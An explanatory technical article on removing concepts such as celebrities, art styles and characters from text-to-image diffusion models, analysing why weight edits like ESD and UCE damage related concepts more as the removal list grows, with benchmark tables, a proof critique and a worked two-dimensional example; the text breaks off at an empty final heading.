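# Why editing a model's weights to remove concepts scales poorly with the number of concepts

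## What is concept removal, and why would anyone need to remove thousands of concepts?

Concept removal means changing a trained generative model, or the way it runs, so that it stops producing a chosen thing, such as a celebrity's face, an artist's style or a cartoon character, but still produces everything else as before. Researchers also call it concept erasure or unlearning, although the survey *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) reserves "unlearning" for cancelling the influence of particular training examples, usually for privacy reasons. Most of the research concerns text-to-image diffusion models, which turn a written description into a picture.

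Suppose the owner of the Peanuts comics asks a company to make its image generator stop drawing Snoopy. The company wants the prompt "graffiti of Snoopy" to produce an image without Snoopy, without changing how the generator draws graffiti, ordinary dogs or Mickey Mouse. In *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023) built their main experiment around Snoopy.

A provider's full list could be much longer. Image generators train on pictures and captions scraped from the web, which nobody can filter exhaustively, so they can reproduce protected styles, recognisable people and explicit images (*VisualErase*, 2026). *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) cites a count of more than 1,800 artistic styles that diffusion models can imitate, and lawsuits over that imitation. For faces, *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024)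 collected 200 celebrities. When Stable Diffusion 1.4, the open model used in most of these experiments, generated their portraits, a face detector identified them correctly more than 99% of the time. Explicit content has no proper name to delete, so *MACE* approximated it with the phrases "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual".

Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) compiled the largest set for *Erasing Thousands of Concepts*. They assembled pools of 2,306 celebrities, 1,734 styles and 1,016 characters, and selected 2,072 of these for removal. Researchers drew up such lists themselves rather than taking them from requests that a provider received, so the need for thousands of removals is a plausible projection rather than a documented workload.

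Retraining a model on cleaned data is expensive and works poorly. According to Lu and colleagues, retraining Stable Diffusion takes over 150,000 hours on A100 graphics processors. Version 2.1 was trained on data filtered to remove explicit images, but its outputs for 4,703 risky prompts still contained 586 detected exposed body parts, compared with 743 for version 1.4. Filtering prompts or finished images is much cheaper, but a user with the source code can delete the filter, and *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) describes prompt-level filters as brittle against modified or adversarial prompts.

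### From prompt to picture

To train a diffusion model, a program adds random noise to a picture step by step, and a neural network learns to predict that noise using the caption as a guide. To generate a new picture, the network starts from pure noise, predicts the noise in it, subtracts a portion and repeats, often for 20 to 50 steps. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end. Rough outlines appear before details, so a portrait begins as a face that could be anyone's and becomes recognizable as a particular person only after some steps.

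Before the prompt reaches the network, it passes through a text encoder, usually CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into an embedding, a vector of typically 768 or more numbers. It also mixes context into every vector, so traces of one word end up in the vectors of its neighbours. When Lu and colleagues replaced the vector for "puppy" with that of the end-of-prompt marker, the generator still drew a puppy.

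At every denoising step, the embeddings enter the network through cross-attention layers. Each layer has two matrices, W_K and W_V, called the cross-attention projections. They map a token's embedding c to a key, k = W_K c, and a value, v = W_V c, while each region of the partly denoised image provides a query, q. The layer compares q with all the keys, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and sums the values using those weights. In matrix form, the output is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the dimension of a key. Roughly, a word's key determines where in the image it has an effect, and its value determines what it contributes there. Many removal methods therefore target these two matrices.

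Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 have a different, transformer-based architecture. Seo and colleagues left three methods out of their tests on that model because those methods target cross-attention layers, so results from version 1.4 do not necessarily apply to newer models.

### Targets, anchors and retained concepts

In the Peanuts request, Snoopy is the target concept. The editor usually also picks a harmless anchor concept, and the method maps the target to it so that the prompt still produces a sensible picture. *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses "dog" as the anchor for Snoopy. Gandikota and colleagues use the word "art" as the anchor for an artist's style and an empty prompt as the anchor for nudity.

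Retained concepts are those that the model should still produce as before. An editor can list some of them, such as Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob and a hundred celebrities, but the model can draw far more than anyone could write down, and users will ask for things that nobody listed. Lu and colleagues also say that removing a target concept should cover its synonyms, so that a model without "airplane" does not draw one when the prompt uses another word for it.

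### Three places to intervene

Weight editing changes the model's own parameters. One way to do this is fine-tuning, which trains the model further towards a new goal. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) steers the network's predictions away from the target, while Concept Ablation trains the network to treat the target as its anchor. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on the model's predictions usually takes thousands of training iterations. A closed-form edit instead computes the new weights from an equation, without training. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), the method of Gandikota and colleagues, aims for new projections that send each target's embedding to the output its anchor used to get, and each listed retained concept's embedding to its old output. The equation has an exact best compromise between these goals, which a computer finds in under a minute. MACE, the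 method of Lu and colleagues, combines the two approaches. It trains a small module for each concept but then merges all the modules into the projections, so it still counts as weight editing.

An adapter is a small trainable module that sits beside a layer and adds a correction to that layer's output, leaving the original weights unchanged. The version by Lyu and colleagues has a single internal dimension and adds about 0.05% to the model's size. A model can hold several adapters at once. Some designs include a gate that switches an adapter on only when the prompt appears to involve the concept it targets, so the Van Gogh adapter barely affects a request for a Picasso.

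Other methods suppress a concept without changing the weights. Prompt-level interventions change the prompt or its embedding before it reaches the generator. One technique in the survey by Xie and colleagues subtracts the vector of a harmful word from the embedding, in proportion to a risk score. Activation-level interventions change the values that the network computes as it runs. CASteer, for example, records these values for examples with and without the concept, averages the differences into a "steering vector", and uses that vector during generation to weaken the concept.

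### How researchers measure success

A good removal method has to do well on targets and on retained concepts, and several measures point in opposite directions for the two.

| Measure | What it compares | Good direction |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy | The picture and the name in the prompt | Low on targets, high on retained concepts |
| Harmonic mean | Removal and preservation in one figure | High |
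| CLIP score | The picture and the text of the prompt | Low on targets, high on retained concepts |
| FID | Two sets of pictures | Low on retained concepts |
| LPIPS | Two pictures from the same prompt and starting noise | Low on retained concepts |

Accuracy is the easiest metric to interpret. The tester uses the edited model to generate 500 pictures of removed celebrities, runs a face detector over them, and counts how often the detector's top prediction is the person named in the prompt. If 10 of the 500 match, accuracy on targets is 2%. Retained accuracy is the same measurement for celebrities the model should still be able to depict. Li and colleagues measured 89.66% on their retained celebrities before any edit, so even an unedited model falls short of 100%.

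A model can score well on either figure alone, because leaving it untouched preserves everything and wrecking it removes every target. Researchers combine the two in a harmonic mean, H = 2 / (1/(1 − target accuracy) + 1/(retained accuracy)), which stays low if either part is low. In one test by Li and colleagues, the untouched model had a target accuracy of 91.99%, so its removal success was 8.01%. Its retained accuracy was 89.66%. An ordinary average of 8.01 and 89.66 would be about 49, but the harmonic mean is 14.7. For single objects, Lu and colleagues add synonyms as a third term. After they removed "cat", a classifier recognised 2.22% of the cats, 3.91% of the pictures generated from synonyms and 98.85% of nine other kinds of object, for a harmonic mean of 97.56. When they used UCE to remove "airplane", the classifier still recognised 40.32% of the airplanes and 49.83% of the synonym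 pictures. The harmonic mean fell to 64.09, even though the classifier recognised 98.79% of the other objects.

The CLIP score, which rates how well a picture matches a text, is harder to interpret because a picture without Snoopy does not score zero on "Snoopy". Li and colleagues report 28.51 before their edit and 23.50 after it, and they argue that lowering the score further once Snoopy has gone usually harms other concepts. Scores can be compared only within one paper because the scale differs between papers (Lyu and colleagues report 74.43 for the same model and character). A more serious problem, according to Seo and colleagues, is that a general collapse in image quality also lowers the score on targets and so looks like successful removal. For their large test, they instead asked 203 people whether the concept was still there and whether the picture still looked good, and collected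 8,120 responses.

FID, short for Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the statistics of two sets of pictures. It measures how far an edit has changed a concept when the edited model's pictures are compared with the original model's pictures of the same concept, and general realism when they are compared with real photographs. When Lyu and colleagues removed Snoopy with ESD, the FID between the edited and original models' pictures of Mickey Mouse was 129.07, while the FID against photographs rose only from 13.24 to 13.68. A paper that reports only the FID against photographs can therefore miss heavy damage to concepts close to the target. The comparison with the original model, however, also registers harmless changes, such as a different background. KID, which Seo and colleagues use, is similar to FID, and lower is better for both. LPIPS applies the same idea to single pairs of pictures.

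### What "many concepts" can mean

In joint removal, the editor takes the original model and a whole list of concepts and removes them all in one operation. Lu and colleagues removed 100 celebrities this way, and Seo and colleagues removed 2,072 concepts.

A provider who acts on requests as they come in removes concepts sequentially, starting each removal from the model the previous one produced. Lu and colleagues warn that fine-tuning for one concept after another is prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses earlier learning when it is trained on something new, whereas fine-tuning for all of them in parallel makes the removals interfere with each other. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) treats sequential removal as a distinct problem. A provider could avoid it by returning to the original model each time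 and jointly removing every concept requested so far, but would then have to repeat the earlier work.

Some lists of concepts to remove have no fixed end. Lyu and colleagues point out that social norms and legal rules keep changing, and new celebrities and characters keep appearing. Experiments can only test lists of finite length, and a good result at 100 or 2,000 concepts is weak evidence about a list that keeps growing. It is more informative to measure how fast the damage grows as the list gets longer.

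### The scaling claim of 2023

Lyu and colleagues made an early and clear case against weight editing in a December 2023 preprint, which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2024. They write that existing methods make the model's parameters drift when removing a concept. The drift alters all the model's pictures, deforms some of them and erodes other concepts to varying degrees, an effect that is "more evident with multi-concept erased". They informally call the worst of it "concept erosion", where the model starts to forget concepts that nobody asked to remove.

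The measurements behind the claim cover only a few concepts. Lyu and colleagues measured how three fine-tuning methods performed when removing one, two and three cartoon characters, and showed sample pictures for up to twenty concepts. They compared each edited model's pictures with the original model's using FID, which is higher when the pictures differ more. With ESD, the FID for Pikachu was 72 after removing Snoopy, 114 after also removing Mickey Mouse, and 137 after also removing SpongeBob. Selective Amnesia did worse, with the FID rising from 43 to 130 to 168. The results for Concept Ablation fit the claim less well. The FID for Pikachu rose from 71 to 105 and then fell slightly to 103, while pictures of dogs moved closer to the original with each further removal, from 96 to 79 to 67.

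The comparison also included no closed-form edit, and Lyu and colleagues were recommending their own adapter. In the same year, Gandikota and colleagues claimed nearly the opposite for UCE, that it "scales seamlessly to concurrent edits", and later groups, including Li and colleagues, designed weight edits to avoid the growing damage. The claim by Lyu and colleagues is therefore best treated as a hypothesis, based on three short lists and one kind of weight editing. The drift may be a flaw in the particular methods they tried, or it may result from storing many removals in one set of weights. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing why an edit that removes Snoopy also affects images of Mickey Mouse.

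## Why does removing one concept damage others?

Fine-tuning shows the problem in its simplest form, because the training target can concern a single concept and still change pictures of many others. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), introduced in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), is an early method that later papers still use as a baseline. It uses two copies of the generator. One copy, with weights θ*, stays frozen, and training changes the other, with weights θ. At each training step the trainable copy receives a partly noised picture x_t, the step number t and a prompt c, such as "horse". Training then pushes its noise prediction towards

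ε_θ*(x_t, t) − η [ε_θ*(x_t, c, t) − ε_θ*(x_t, t)].

Here ε_θ*(x_t, t) is the frozen copy's prediction without a prompt, and ε_θ*(x_t, c, t) is its prediction with the prompt "horse". The bracket is the difference that the word "horse" makes. Ordinary generation adds a multiple of this difference so that the picture matches the prompt. ESD instead subtracts η times the difference. Suppose the frozen copy predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with "horse" at one position in the picture. With η = 1, the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the word now steers the picture away from horses. *Receler* (2023), a later method with the same target, writes the loss as the squared distance between the model's prediction and that target, averaged over pictures and steps.

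ESD has two main variants. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u trains the other layers. Those layers process the picture whatever the prompt contains, so ESD-u can suppress a concept even when the prompt does not name it.

The formula contains no term for donkeys, castles or anything else that the model should keep. *All but One* (2023) points out a related gap. Training that changes the prompted prediction without controlling the unprompted one may harm the whole model, so the paper adds a penalty for changes to the unprompted prediction. The penalty protects the model's general behaviour, but the output for a donkey prompt can still get worse.

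### How a training step for "horse" moves "donkey"

A single cross-attention projection is enough to show the effect. The matrix W turns the embedding h of the word "horse" into the value Wh. Let g be the direction in which changing that value would increase the loss fastest. A gradient step of size α replaces W with

W − α g hᵀ.

Now apply the new matrix to d, the embedding of "donkey". The result is

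Wd − α (h·d) g.

The donkey's value has moved in the same direction g as the horse's, by an amount proportional to the dot product h·d, which measures how closely the two embeddings point the same way. If both embeddings have length 1 and their dot product is 0.8, the donkey's value moves 80% as far as the horse's. It stays the same only if the two embeddings are perpendicular. The size of the shift depends on how the text encoder represents the two words, not on whether donkeys look like horses.

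Real training takes hundreds of steps through many layers, and a prompt has several tokens. A step for "a photo of a horse" also changes what the matrix does with "photo", which many other prompts contain. The same principle still holds approximately for small steps in the full network. If a weight strongly affects both the horse output and the donkey output, changing it to alter one also alters the other.

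Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, measured this spread in Stable Diffusion 1.4 after removing "horse" with six fine-tuning methods, including ESD. They recorded the output of a cross-attention layer in the middle of the network before and after each removal, using prompts that differed only in the concept word. With TRUST, a method that trains only the neurons most associated with the target, the activations moved by an average of 15.8 for horse prompts, 8.8 for pony, donkey and deer prompts, and 3.1 for castle and car prompts. All six methods moved the activations for the related animals further than those for the castle and the car, although the gap was only 0.9 for one method.

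Overlap between embeddings may not fully explain the damage. Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026) warn in *I-CARE* that earlier work assumed retained concepts are damaged because they are close to the removed one inside the model, though biased training data or badly chosen settings could also be the cause. In one of their examples, removing George W. Bush changed pictures of Tony Blair but not those of Arnold Schwarzenegger. All three are politicians, so a shared category does not predict which retained concept will be damaged.

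### Which concepts suffer

The broadest test of this question with ordinary prompts is EraseBench, a set of more than 100 concepts that Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, assembled to find damage near the target. They asked a language model for concepts closely related to each target and checked by hand that an image generator could draw them. The benchmark covers four kinds of relationship:

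- visually similar objects, such as tiger and lynx when the target is "cat"
- artists with similar styles, such as Cézanne when the target is Van Gogh
- members of the same broader category, such as guppy when the target is "goldfish"
- binomial pairs, which people often mention together, such as sun and moon or lock and key

Amara and colleagues tested five removal methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, removing one concept at a time. For each concept, they used at least ten prompts, generated ten pictures per prompt, and classified each picture with CLIP. The table gives the average percentage of pictures that the classifier recognised.

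| Method | Removed objects | Visually similar objects | Removed artists | Similar artists | Binomial partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 86.5 | 85.0 | 72.3 | 69.0 | 88.5 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 15.1 | 40.3 | 70.6 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 21.1 | 61.0 | 86.1 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 65.4 | 8.7 | 22.8 | 57.5 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 20.2 | 49.2 | 70.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 14.5 | 27.4 | 64.6 |

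UCE, the closed-form edit, damaged related concepts the least, but it also removed the target objects and artists the least thoroughly. Related styles were damaged more than related objects. Receler, which adds an adapter and leaves the original weights unchanged, cut recognition of similar artists from 69.0% to 22.8%, so keeping the weights fixed does not guarantee that neighbouring concepts survive.

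The damage was concentrated in concepts closely related to the target. After Receler removed "cat", recognition of tigers fell from 100% to 27% and of lynxes from 94% to 12%, while the classifier still recognised every hot-air balloon and every house. The other four methods also kept both unrelated concepts at 100%. However, these pictures are easy to classify, so their quality can decline without lowering the score.

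Similarity alone does not predict which related concepts a removal will damage. When UCE removed "goat", recognition of sheep dropped from 99% to 37%, but bighorn sheep stayed at 96%. When AdvUnlearn removed "goat", sheep stayed at 95%, but ibex fell from 46% to 14%.

Classifier accuracy also misses some of the harm. Amara and colleagues scored pictures with a second model, which was trained on human ratings and gives higher scores to pictures with fewer visible defects. After UCE removed "cat", the score for related animals fell from 87.7 to 72.4, although the classifier still recognised 90% of the tigers. Eleven people then each compared 50 pairs of pictures, with one picture in each pair from the original model and the other from the UCE model. They preferred the originals for overall quality and found fewer distortions in them.

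All these concepts come from a list built to be difficult, so the results show the harm to concepts close to the target, not the average harm to everything a model can draw. Another experiment suggests that this harm is hard to avoid. Amara and colleagues added tiger, panther and other related animals to the list of concepts that the method should protect while it removed "cat". The model drew the related animals better, though with some distortions, but cats began to reappear, and they did so more as more related concepts were protected.

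### Overlap as a lower limit on damage

Wang and colleagues argue that no method can avoid this trade-off, because related concepts share part of the model's internal representation. For their measurements, they compute a vector for each prompt by running it through the unedited model, stopping at step 25 of 50, and averaging the output of the middle cross-attention layer over all positions in the picture. The activation region of "horse" is the set of these vectors from all prompts whose pictures contain a horse.

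The entanglement coefficient κ is the fraction of the target's region that other concepts also occupy. Since single points have no volume, the definition first thickens every region by a small radius ρ:

κ = volume(target region ∩ union of all other regions) / volume(target region).

κ ranges from 0, when the target shares no space with other concepts, to 1, when it shares all of its space. Nobody can compute volumes directly in a space with so many dimensions, so Wang and colleagues estimate κ from samples. They take 50 prompts for the target and count how many of the resulting vectors lie close to a vector from a neighbouring concept, where "close" means no further than the median distance between two of the target's own vectors. The estimates are 0.89 for dog, 0.82 for bear, 0.81 for horse, 0.77 for cat and 0.27 for castle. Castle has six neighbours, including palace and fortress, but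 each covers only 5% to 12% of its vectors.

The theorem connects κ to two other quantities. The first, ε, is the highest probability with which any prompt may still produce the target after the edit. This limit also applies to indirect prompts such as "a jockey at the racetrack", from which the unedited model often draws a horse. The second, γ, limits collateral damage, measured as the average distance that the activations of prompts for other concepts move.

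Wang and colleagues make two assumptions. The first, smoothness, is that moving an activation by a distance s changes the probability that the picture contains the target by at most L·s, for some constant L. The second, displacement, is that successful removal moves every activation in the target's region by at least some distance Δ.

The argument then runs as follows. A prompt that reliably produced a horse must now produce one with probability at most ε, so that probability has dropped by at least 1 − ε. By the smoothness assumption, the activation has moved by at least (1 − ε)/L. By the displacement assumption, everything in the horse region moves at least this far, including the part that other animals occupy. If a share κ of the prompts for other concepts falls in that part, the average movement over all those prompts is at least κ times the distance. Hence

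γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L.

If castle and horse are removed equally strongly, with ε = 0.05 for both, the lower limit on γ is 0.27 × 0.95/L ≈ 0.26/L for castle and 0.81 × 0.95/L ≈ 0.77/L for horse, three times as much. Wang and colleagues estimated L at about 0.174 by comparing pairs of prompts in the unedited model, which gives limits of roughly 1.5 and 4.4 in units of activation distance. Weaker removal lowers the limit, but ε for horse would have to rise to about 0.68 to match castle's limit, and some prompts could then still produce a horse two times out of three. If κ is above zero, complete removal (ε = 0) always causes some damage (γ > 0).

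### Thirteen methods on the same targets

To test whether real methods face this trade-off, Wang and colleagues removed each of the five targets with up to thirteen methods. Erasure is the percentage of pictures generated from prompts naming the target in which a CLIP classifier no longer recognises the target. Neighbour preservation is the classifier's accuracy on pictures of neighbouring concepts, as a percentage of its accuracy on the unedited model's pictures. Both columns are averages over the targets.

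| Method | Kind | Erasure | Neighbour preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Closed-form edit | 80.6 | 88.6 |
| RECE | Closed-form edit | 99.4 | 56.1 |
| ESD | Fine-tuning | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| SalUn | Fine-tuning | 93.7 | 58.4 |
| EraseDiff | Fine-tuning | 79.4 | 73.4 |
| CPE | Fine-tuning | 99.6 | 71.9 |
| TRUST | Fine-tuning | 94.2 | 76.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | Fine-tuning against adversarial prompts | 98.5 | 71.5 |
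| STEREO | Fine-tuning against adversarial prompts | 99.8 | 18.0 |
| SEOT | Change during generation | 82.6 | 85.1 |
| SAeUron | Change during generation | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| SLD | Change during generation | 99.6 | 58.8 |
| SAFREE | Change during generation | 91.4 | 64.7 |

No method averages above 90 on erasure and also above 80 on preserving neighbouring concepts. The kind of method matters less than how broadly it acts. For example, neither SLD nor SEOT changes the weights, but their results differ. SLD removes nearly all of the target concept and loses two fifths of its accuracy on neighbouring concepts, while SEOT preserves the neighbours but removes less of the target. Twelve of the thirteen methods kept accuracy on unrelated concepts above 85% of its original level, so the damage is again mostly limited to neighbouring concepts.

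The ordering by κ is clearest for STEREO, which searches for artificial words that still produce the target after a first removal, then suppresses all the directions those words span. Its neighbour preservation falls as κ rises: 31.96 for castle, 27.60 for cat, 14.71 for horse, 13.75 for bear and 1.81 for dog.

Part of that decline, however, is correct removal that the test counts as damage. Puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, the five neighbours of "dog", are all dogs. A provider who wants a model without dogs would want them removed too, and EraseBench lists puppy and beagle among the paraphrases that a good removal should cover. Four of the five neighbours of "bear" are bears, four of the seven for "horse" are horses (pony, mare, stallion and foal), and one of the five for "cat" is a domestic cat (kitten). Ranking the four animals by the share of neighbours that belong to the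 target concept gives the same order as ranking them by κ, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of overlap from the effect of testing on the target itself.

The same problem affects the estimate of κ for horse. Mares alone cover 78% of the horse vectors, while donkeys cover 41%, zebras 30% and mules 22%. If the neighbours include only animals that are not horses, κ is between 0.41 and 0.81.

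Real collateral damage remains after this correction. The five neighbours of "cat" are kitten, lynx, leopard, tiger and cheetah. Even if STEREO had erased "kitten" completely, the other four could have kept at most about 35% of their accuracy on average.

The link between κ and damage is weaker across a larger set of targets. Wang and colleagues added snake, fish, tree, butterfly and car, with κ from 0.37 to 0.83, and tested four methods on them. Average neighbour preservation fell as κ rose, as predicted, but only from 65.0 to 58.8. The choice of method made a far larger difference. Some individual results passed both thresholds, all on targets with low overlap: SEOT and AdvUnlearn on castle, and ESD on snake. SEOT scored 98.0 on erasure and 98.2 on neighbour preservation for castle.

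The same local damage occurs in FLUX, a newer, transformer-based generator. Wang and colleagues ran a version of ESD on it that trains only the key and value projections. Neighbour preservation fell to between 35.6 and 40.5 for dog, cat and castle, while unrelated concepts kept at least 95% of their accuracy. They could not test the role of κ on FLUX because their estimator gave values near 1 even for an airplane and a teapot.

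### Gaps in the proof

The experiments establish a trade-off for these methods. Whether it applies to every possible method depends on the assumptions, and the displacement assumption is the most doubtful. It requires an edit to move every prompt whose original activation lies in the target's region, including a donkey prompt that happens to land there. But removal counts as successful as long as no prompt produces a horse, so a donkey prompt that never produced one could stay where it was.

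The gradient calculation shows why ordinary fine-tuning has trouble treating the two prompts differently. A gate that takes the prompt as input can switch a correction on for "horse" and leave it off for "donkey", even if the two prompts produce identical activations at the measured layer. The displacement for "donkey" is then exactly zero. Wang and colleagues state that their bound covers only methods that satisfy the displacement assumption, so the theorem does not rule out such a gate.

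The gate still has to activate on the right prompts. If it responds only to the word "horse", a prompt for a jockey at a racetrack can still produce a horse. If it also responds to jockeys and racetracks, it will sometimes interfere with pictures that would not have contained a horse. The severity of this trade-off depends on how well the gate classifies prompts, which depends in part on the text encoder. When Wang and colleagues applied their estimator to text embeddings, nine of ten concepts overlapped completely in the CLIP encoders of SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, but none of five targets overlapped at all in FLUX's T5 encoder.

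The displacement assumption can also fail at a particular layer, as it did for SEOT, which changes the prompt's embedding during generation. Wang and colleagues found no measurable displacement at a later cross-attention layer, although SEOT had removed the target from most pictures. The smoothness assumption has a related weakness. Wang and colleagues tested it by varying prompts in the unedited model, but the proof applies it to a comparison between the original and edited models. An edit after the measured layer could change the picture without changing the measured activation, and then no value of L would satisfy the assumption.

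The step from volume to probability has a more basic problem, because it equates two fractions with different denominators. κ is the fraction of the *target's* region that overlaps with other regions, but the proof needs the fraction of *prompts for other concepts* that land in the overlap. In the list of 65 concepts that the classifier used, "horse" has seven neighbours among the 64 others. If every prompt for those seven landed in the horse region and no other concept's prompts did, the overlap would contain 7/64, or about 11%, of the prompts for other concepts, whereas the proof gives at least 81%. Wang and colleagues state that this step is an additional assumption and justify it by uniform sampling, but uniform sampling does not make the fractions equal. A bound on damage among close neighbours is more plausible, and their experiments measured those neighbours.

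Even among neighbours, the proof has to show that the minimum displacement in the target's region also holds in the thickened region around it. Wang and colleagues justify this step "by continuity", but continuity implies only that points move by similar amounts if they are near enough. It does not guarantee the same minimum across a fixed radius.

Wang and colleagues also offer a numerical check, but it is weak evidence that STEREO operates at the bound. For each of five targets, they took STEREO's measured displacement of the neighbours, treated the bound as an equation and solved it for L. The values lie between 0.0032 and 0.0035, and they interpret this stability as evidence for their claim. But they fitted L to the same measurements that it is supposed to explain, so only its constancy could support the claim. Four of the five targets have similar κ and similar displacements, so the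 check is little more than a single comparison between castle and the animals.

The check also takes its κ values from the middle of the network but its displacements from a later layer, where κ is 0.39 for castle, 0.36 for cat and 0.61 for horse. Using the later layer's κ values instead gives an L of about 0.0050 for castle and 0.0015 for cat, more than a threefold difference. Castle's κ also falls from 0.77 at denoising step 10 to 0.20 at step 40. The ordering of concepts is fairly stable across layers and steps, so κ is more useful for roughly ranking difficult targets than as a value in the formula.

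### From one target to a long list

The theorem covers the removal of one target, and the thirteen-method experiment removed targets one at a time, so extending either result to a long list is an inference. If removing a concept mainly harms its neighbours, a longer list leaves fewer retained concepts without a removed neighbour.

The share of retained concepts that have lost a close neighbour can grow quickly as a provider removes more concepts. Suppose every retained concept starts with seven close neighbours and the provider removes concepts at random. After the provider has removed 1% of all concepts, about 93% of the retained ones still have all seven neighbours. At 10% the figure is about 48%, and at 50% it is below 1%. Real lists are not random, so the losses are concentrated among similar concepts. A provider who removes a thousand celebrities will remove neighbours of almost every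 other celebrity long before removing any neighbours of waterfalls or teapots. Damage should therefore appear first among retained concepts of the same kind as the targets, and a test on unrelated pictures could miss it.

The calculation counts how many concepts are exposed but doesn't measure how much each one is damaged. The effects of two removals near the same retained concept might add up, partly cancel or move it in the same direction. The little evidence from EraseBench is mixed. It compares the defect scores of retained concepts after different removals, where higher is better. The score was 71.9 after removing a target alone and only slightly worse, at 71.4, after also removing an unrelated concept. Removing the target with its own paraphrases gave 78.3, so in that case a longer list produced better pictures. How much damage accumulates on one retained concept depends on how the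 changes combine inside the weights.

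## Why does the damage grow when the same weights must absorb more removals?

How removals combine is easiest to see in closed-form edits, where a formula gives the new weights and each removal contributes a term. The usual starting point is Unified Concept Editing (UCE), a 2023 method by Gandikota and colleagues. SPEED, by Li and colleagues, starts from the same formula and tries to fix it.

### The compromise inside UCE

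UCE edits each key and value projection separately. Call the old matrix W and the change to it Δ. The editor supplies an embedding tᵢ for every target, an embedding aᵢ for its anchor, and an embedding cⱼ for every concept on the retained list. UCE then finds the Δ that makes this total as small as possible:

Σᵢ ‖(W + Δ)tᵢ − Waᵢ‖² + Σⱼ ‖Δcⱼ‖².

The first sum is the erasure error. It is zero when every target produces the output that its anchor used to produce. The second sum is the preservation error, which is zero when the edit changes no output on the retained list. Setting the derivative to zero gives

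Δ = [Σᵢ W(aᵢ − tᵢ)tᵢᵀ] M⁻¹, where M = Σᵢ tᵢtᵢᵀ + Σⱼ cⱼcⱼᵀ.

The vector W(aᵢ − tᵢ) is the shift from target i's old output to its anchor's. The matrix M represents the directions covered by all the listed embeddings. If they do not span the whole space, M has no inverse, so in practice the software adds a small multiple λ of the identity matrix to M.

TIME, an earlier closed-form method for changing a model's assumptions, such as the colour of roses, relied on that identity term alone. The term resists change equally in every direction, so it doesn't protect any particular concept. Gandikota and colleagues give the example of an edit that makes doctors female and also affects teachers. UCE's second sum protects teachers from such an edit, but only if the editor lists them.

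To see how damage builds up, apply the edit to one retained embedding c:

Δc = Σᵢ (tᵢᵀM⁻¹c) W(aᵢ − tᵢ).

Each target adds one term, the shift it needs multiplied by its overlap with c. A gradient step for "horse" moves "donkey" by the same kind of product, with the plain dot product as the multiplier. In this edit, M⁻¹ corrects the overlap and makes it smaller for concepts on the retained list, but it cannot make every overlap zero once there are more embeddings than dimensions.

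In their largest test, Gandikota and colleagues removed n of 1,000 artists and put the rest on the retained list. M sums over all 1,000 artists with equal weight, so it does not depend on n. Each further removal therefore adds one term to the movement of every retained artist and leaves the earlier terms unchanged.

The total grows with the square root of n if the terms point in unrelated directions, because they partly cancel, and with n if they point the same way. For 1,000 random embeddings of 768 numbers each, a typical term is about 1.3% of the shift that a target needs, so 100 unrelated terms add up to about 13%. The names of similar artists overlap more than random vectors do. In the actual test, the pictures held their quality up to 100 removals but had deteriorated sharply by 500, so quality fell less smoothly than this arithmetic for a single matrix would suggest.

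### A worked example in two dimensions

Two dimensions are enough to show both kinds of failure. Let W be the identity matrix, so that each concept's output is simply its embedding, and give three concepts invented coordinates:

- "dog" at (1, 0), which is both the anchor and a retained concept
- "Snoopy" at (0.8, 0.6), the target
- "Mickey Mouse" at (0.6, 0.8), a bystander that nobody has listed

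An exact edit must map (1, 0) to itself, so the first column of the new matrix is (1, 0). It must also map (0.8, 0.6) to (1, 0). The first column contributes (0.8, 0) to that result, so 0.6 times the second column must equal the remaining (0.2, 0), which makes the second column (1/3, 0). The new matrix therefore has rows (1, 1/3) and (0, 0).

Snoopy moves from (0.8, 0.6) to (1, 0), a distance of √(0.2² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.63. Mickey moves from (0.6, 0.8) to about (0.87, 0), a distance of 0.84. Mickey, the bystander, has moved further than Snoopy, the target, even though both errors in UCE's objective are exactly zero. Snoopy differs from a dog mainly in the second coordinate, so the edit deletes that coordinate from every output. Mickey loses more because its second coordinate is 0.8, while Snoopy's is 0.6.

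No better choice of matrix would have avoided this. Mickey's embedding equals 4/3 of Snoopy's minus 7/15 of the dog's, and multiplying by a matrix preserves sums and multiples. Once the edit fixes the outputs for Snoopy and the dog, Mickey's output has to move 4/3 as far as Snoopy's. In 768 dimensions, fixing the outputs of 768 linearly independent embeddings determines the whole matrix, and therefore its output for every other prompt.

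Suppose the editor notices the problem and adds Mickey to the retained list. The dog and Mickey together span the plane, so a matrix that leaves both unchanged leaves everything in the plane unchanged, including Snoopy. No edit can now remove Snoopy and preserve the other two exactly, so UCE's formula returns a compromise. The table shows how far each concept moves.

| Edit | Snoopy (target) | Mickey Mouse | Dog |
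|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edit, Mickey not listed | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0 |
| UCE, Mickey listed, equal weights | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| UCE, Mickey listed, erasure error weighted ten times | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.28 |

When the erasure error and the error on retained concepts have equal weight, the edit moves Snoopy only 41% of the way to the dog and also shifts both retained concepts. Giving the erasure error more weight moves Snoopy 87% of the way but roughly doubles the damage to the retained concepts.

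### Whether the compromise always costs something

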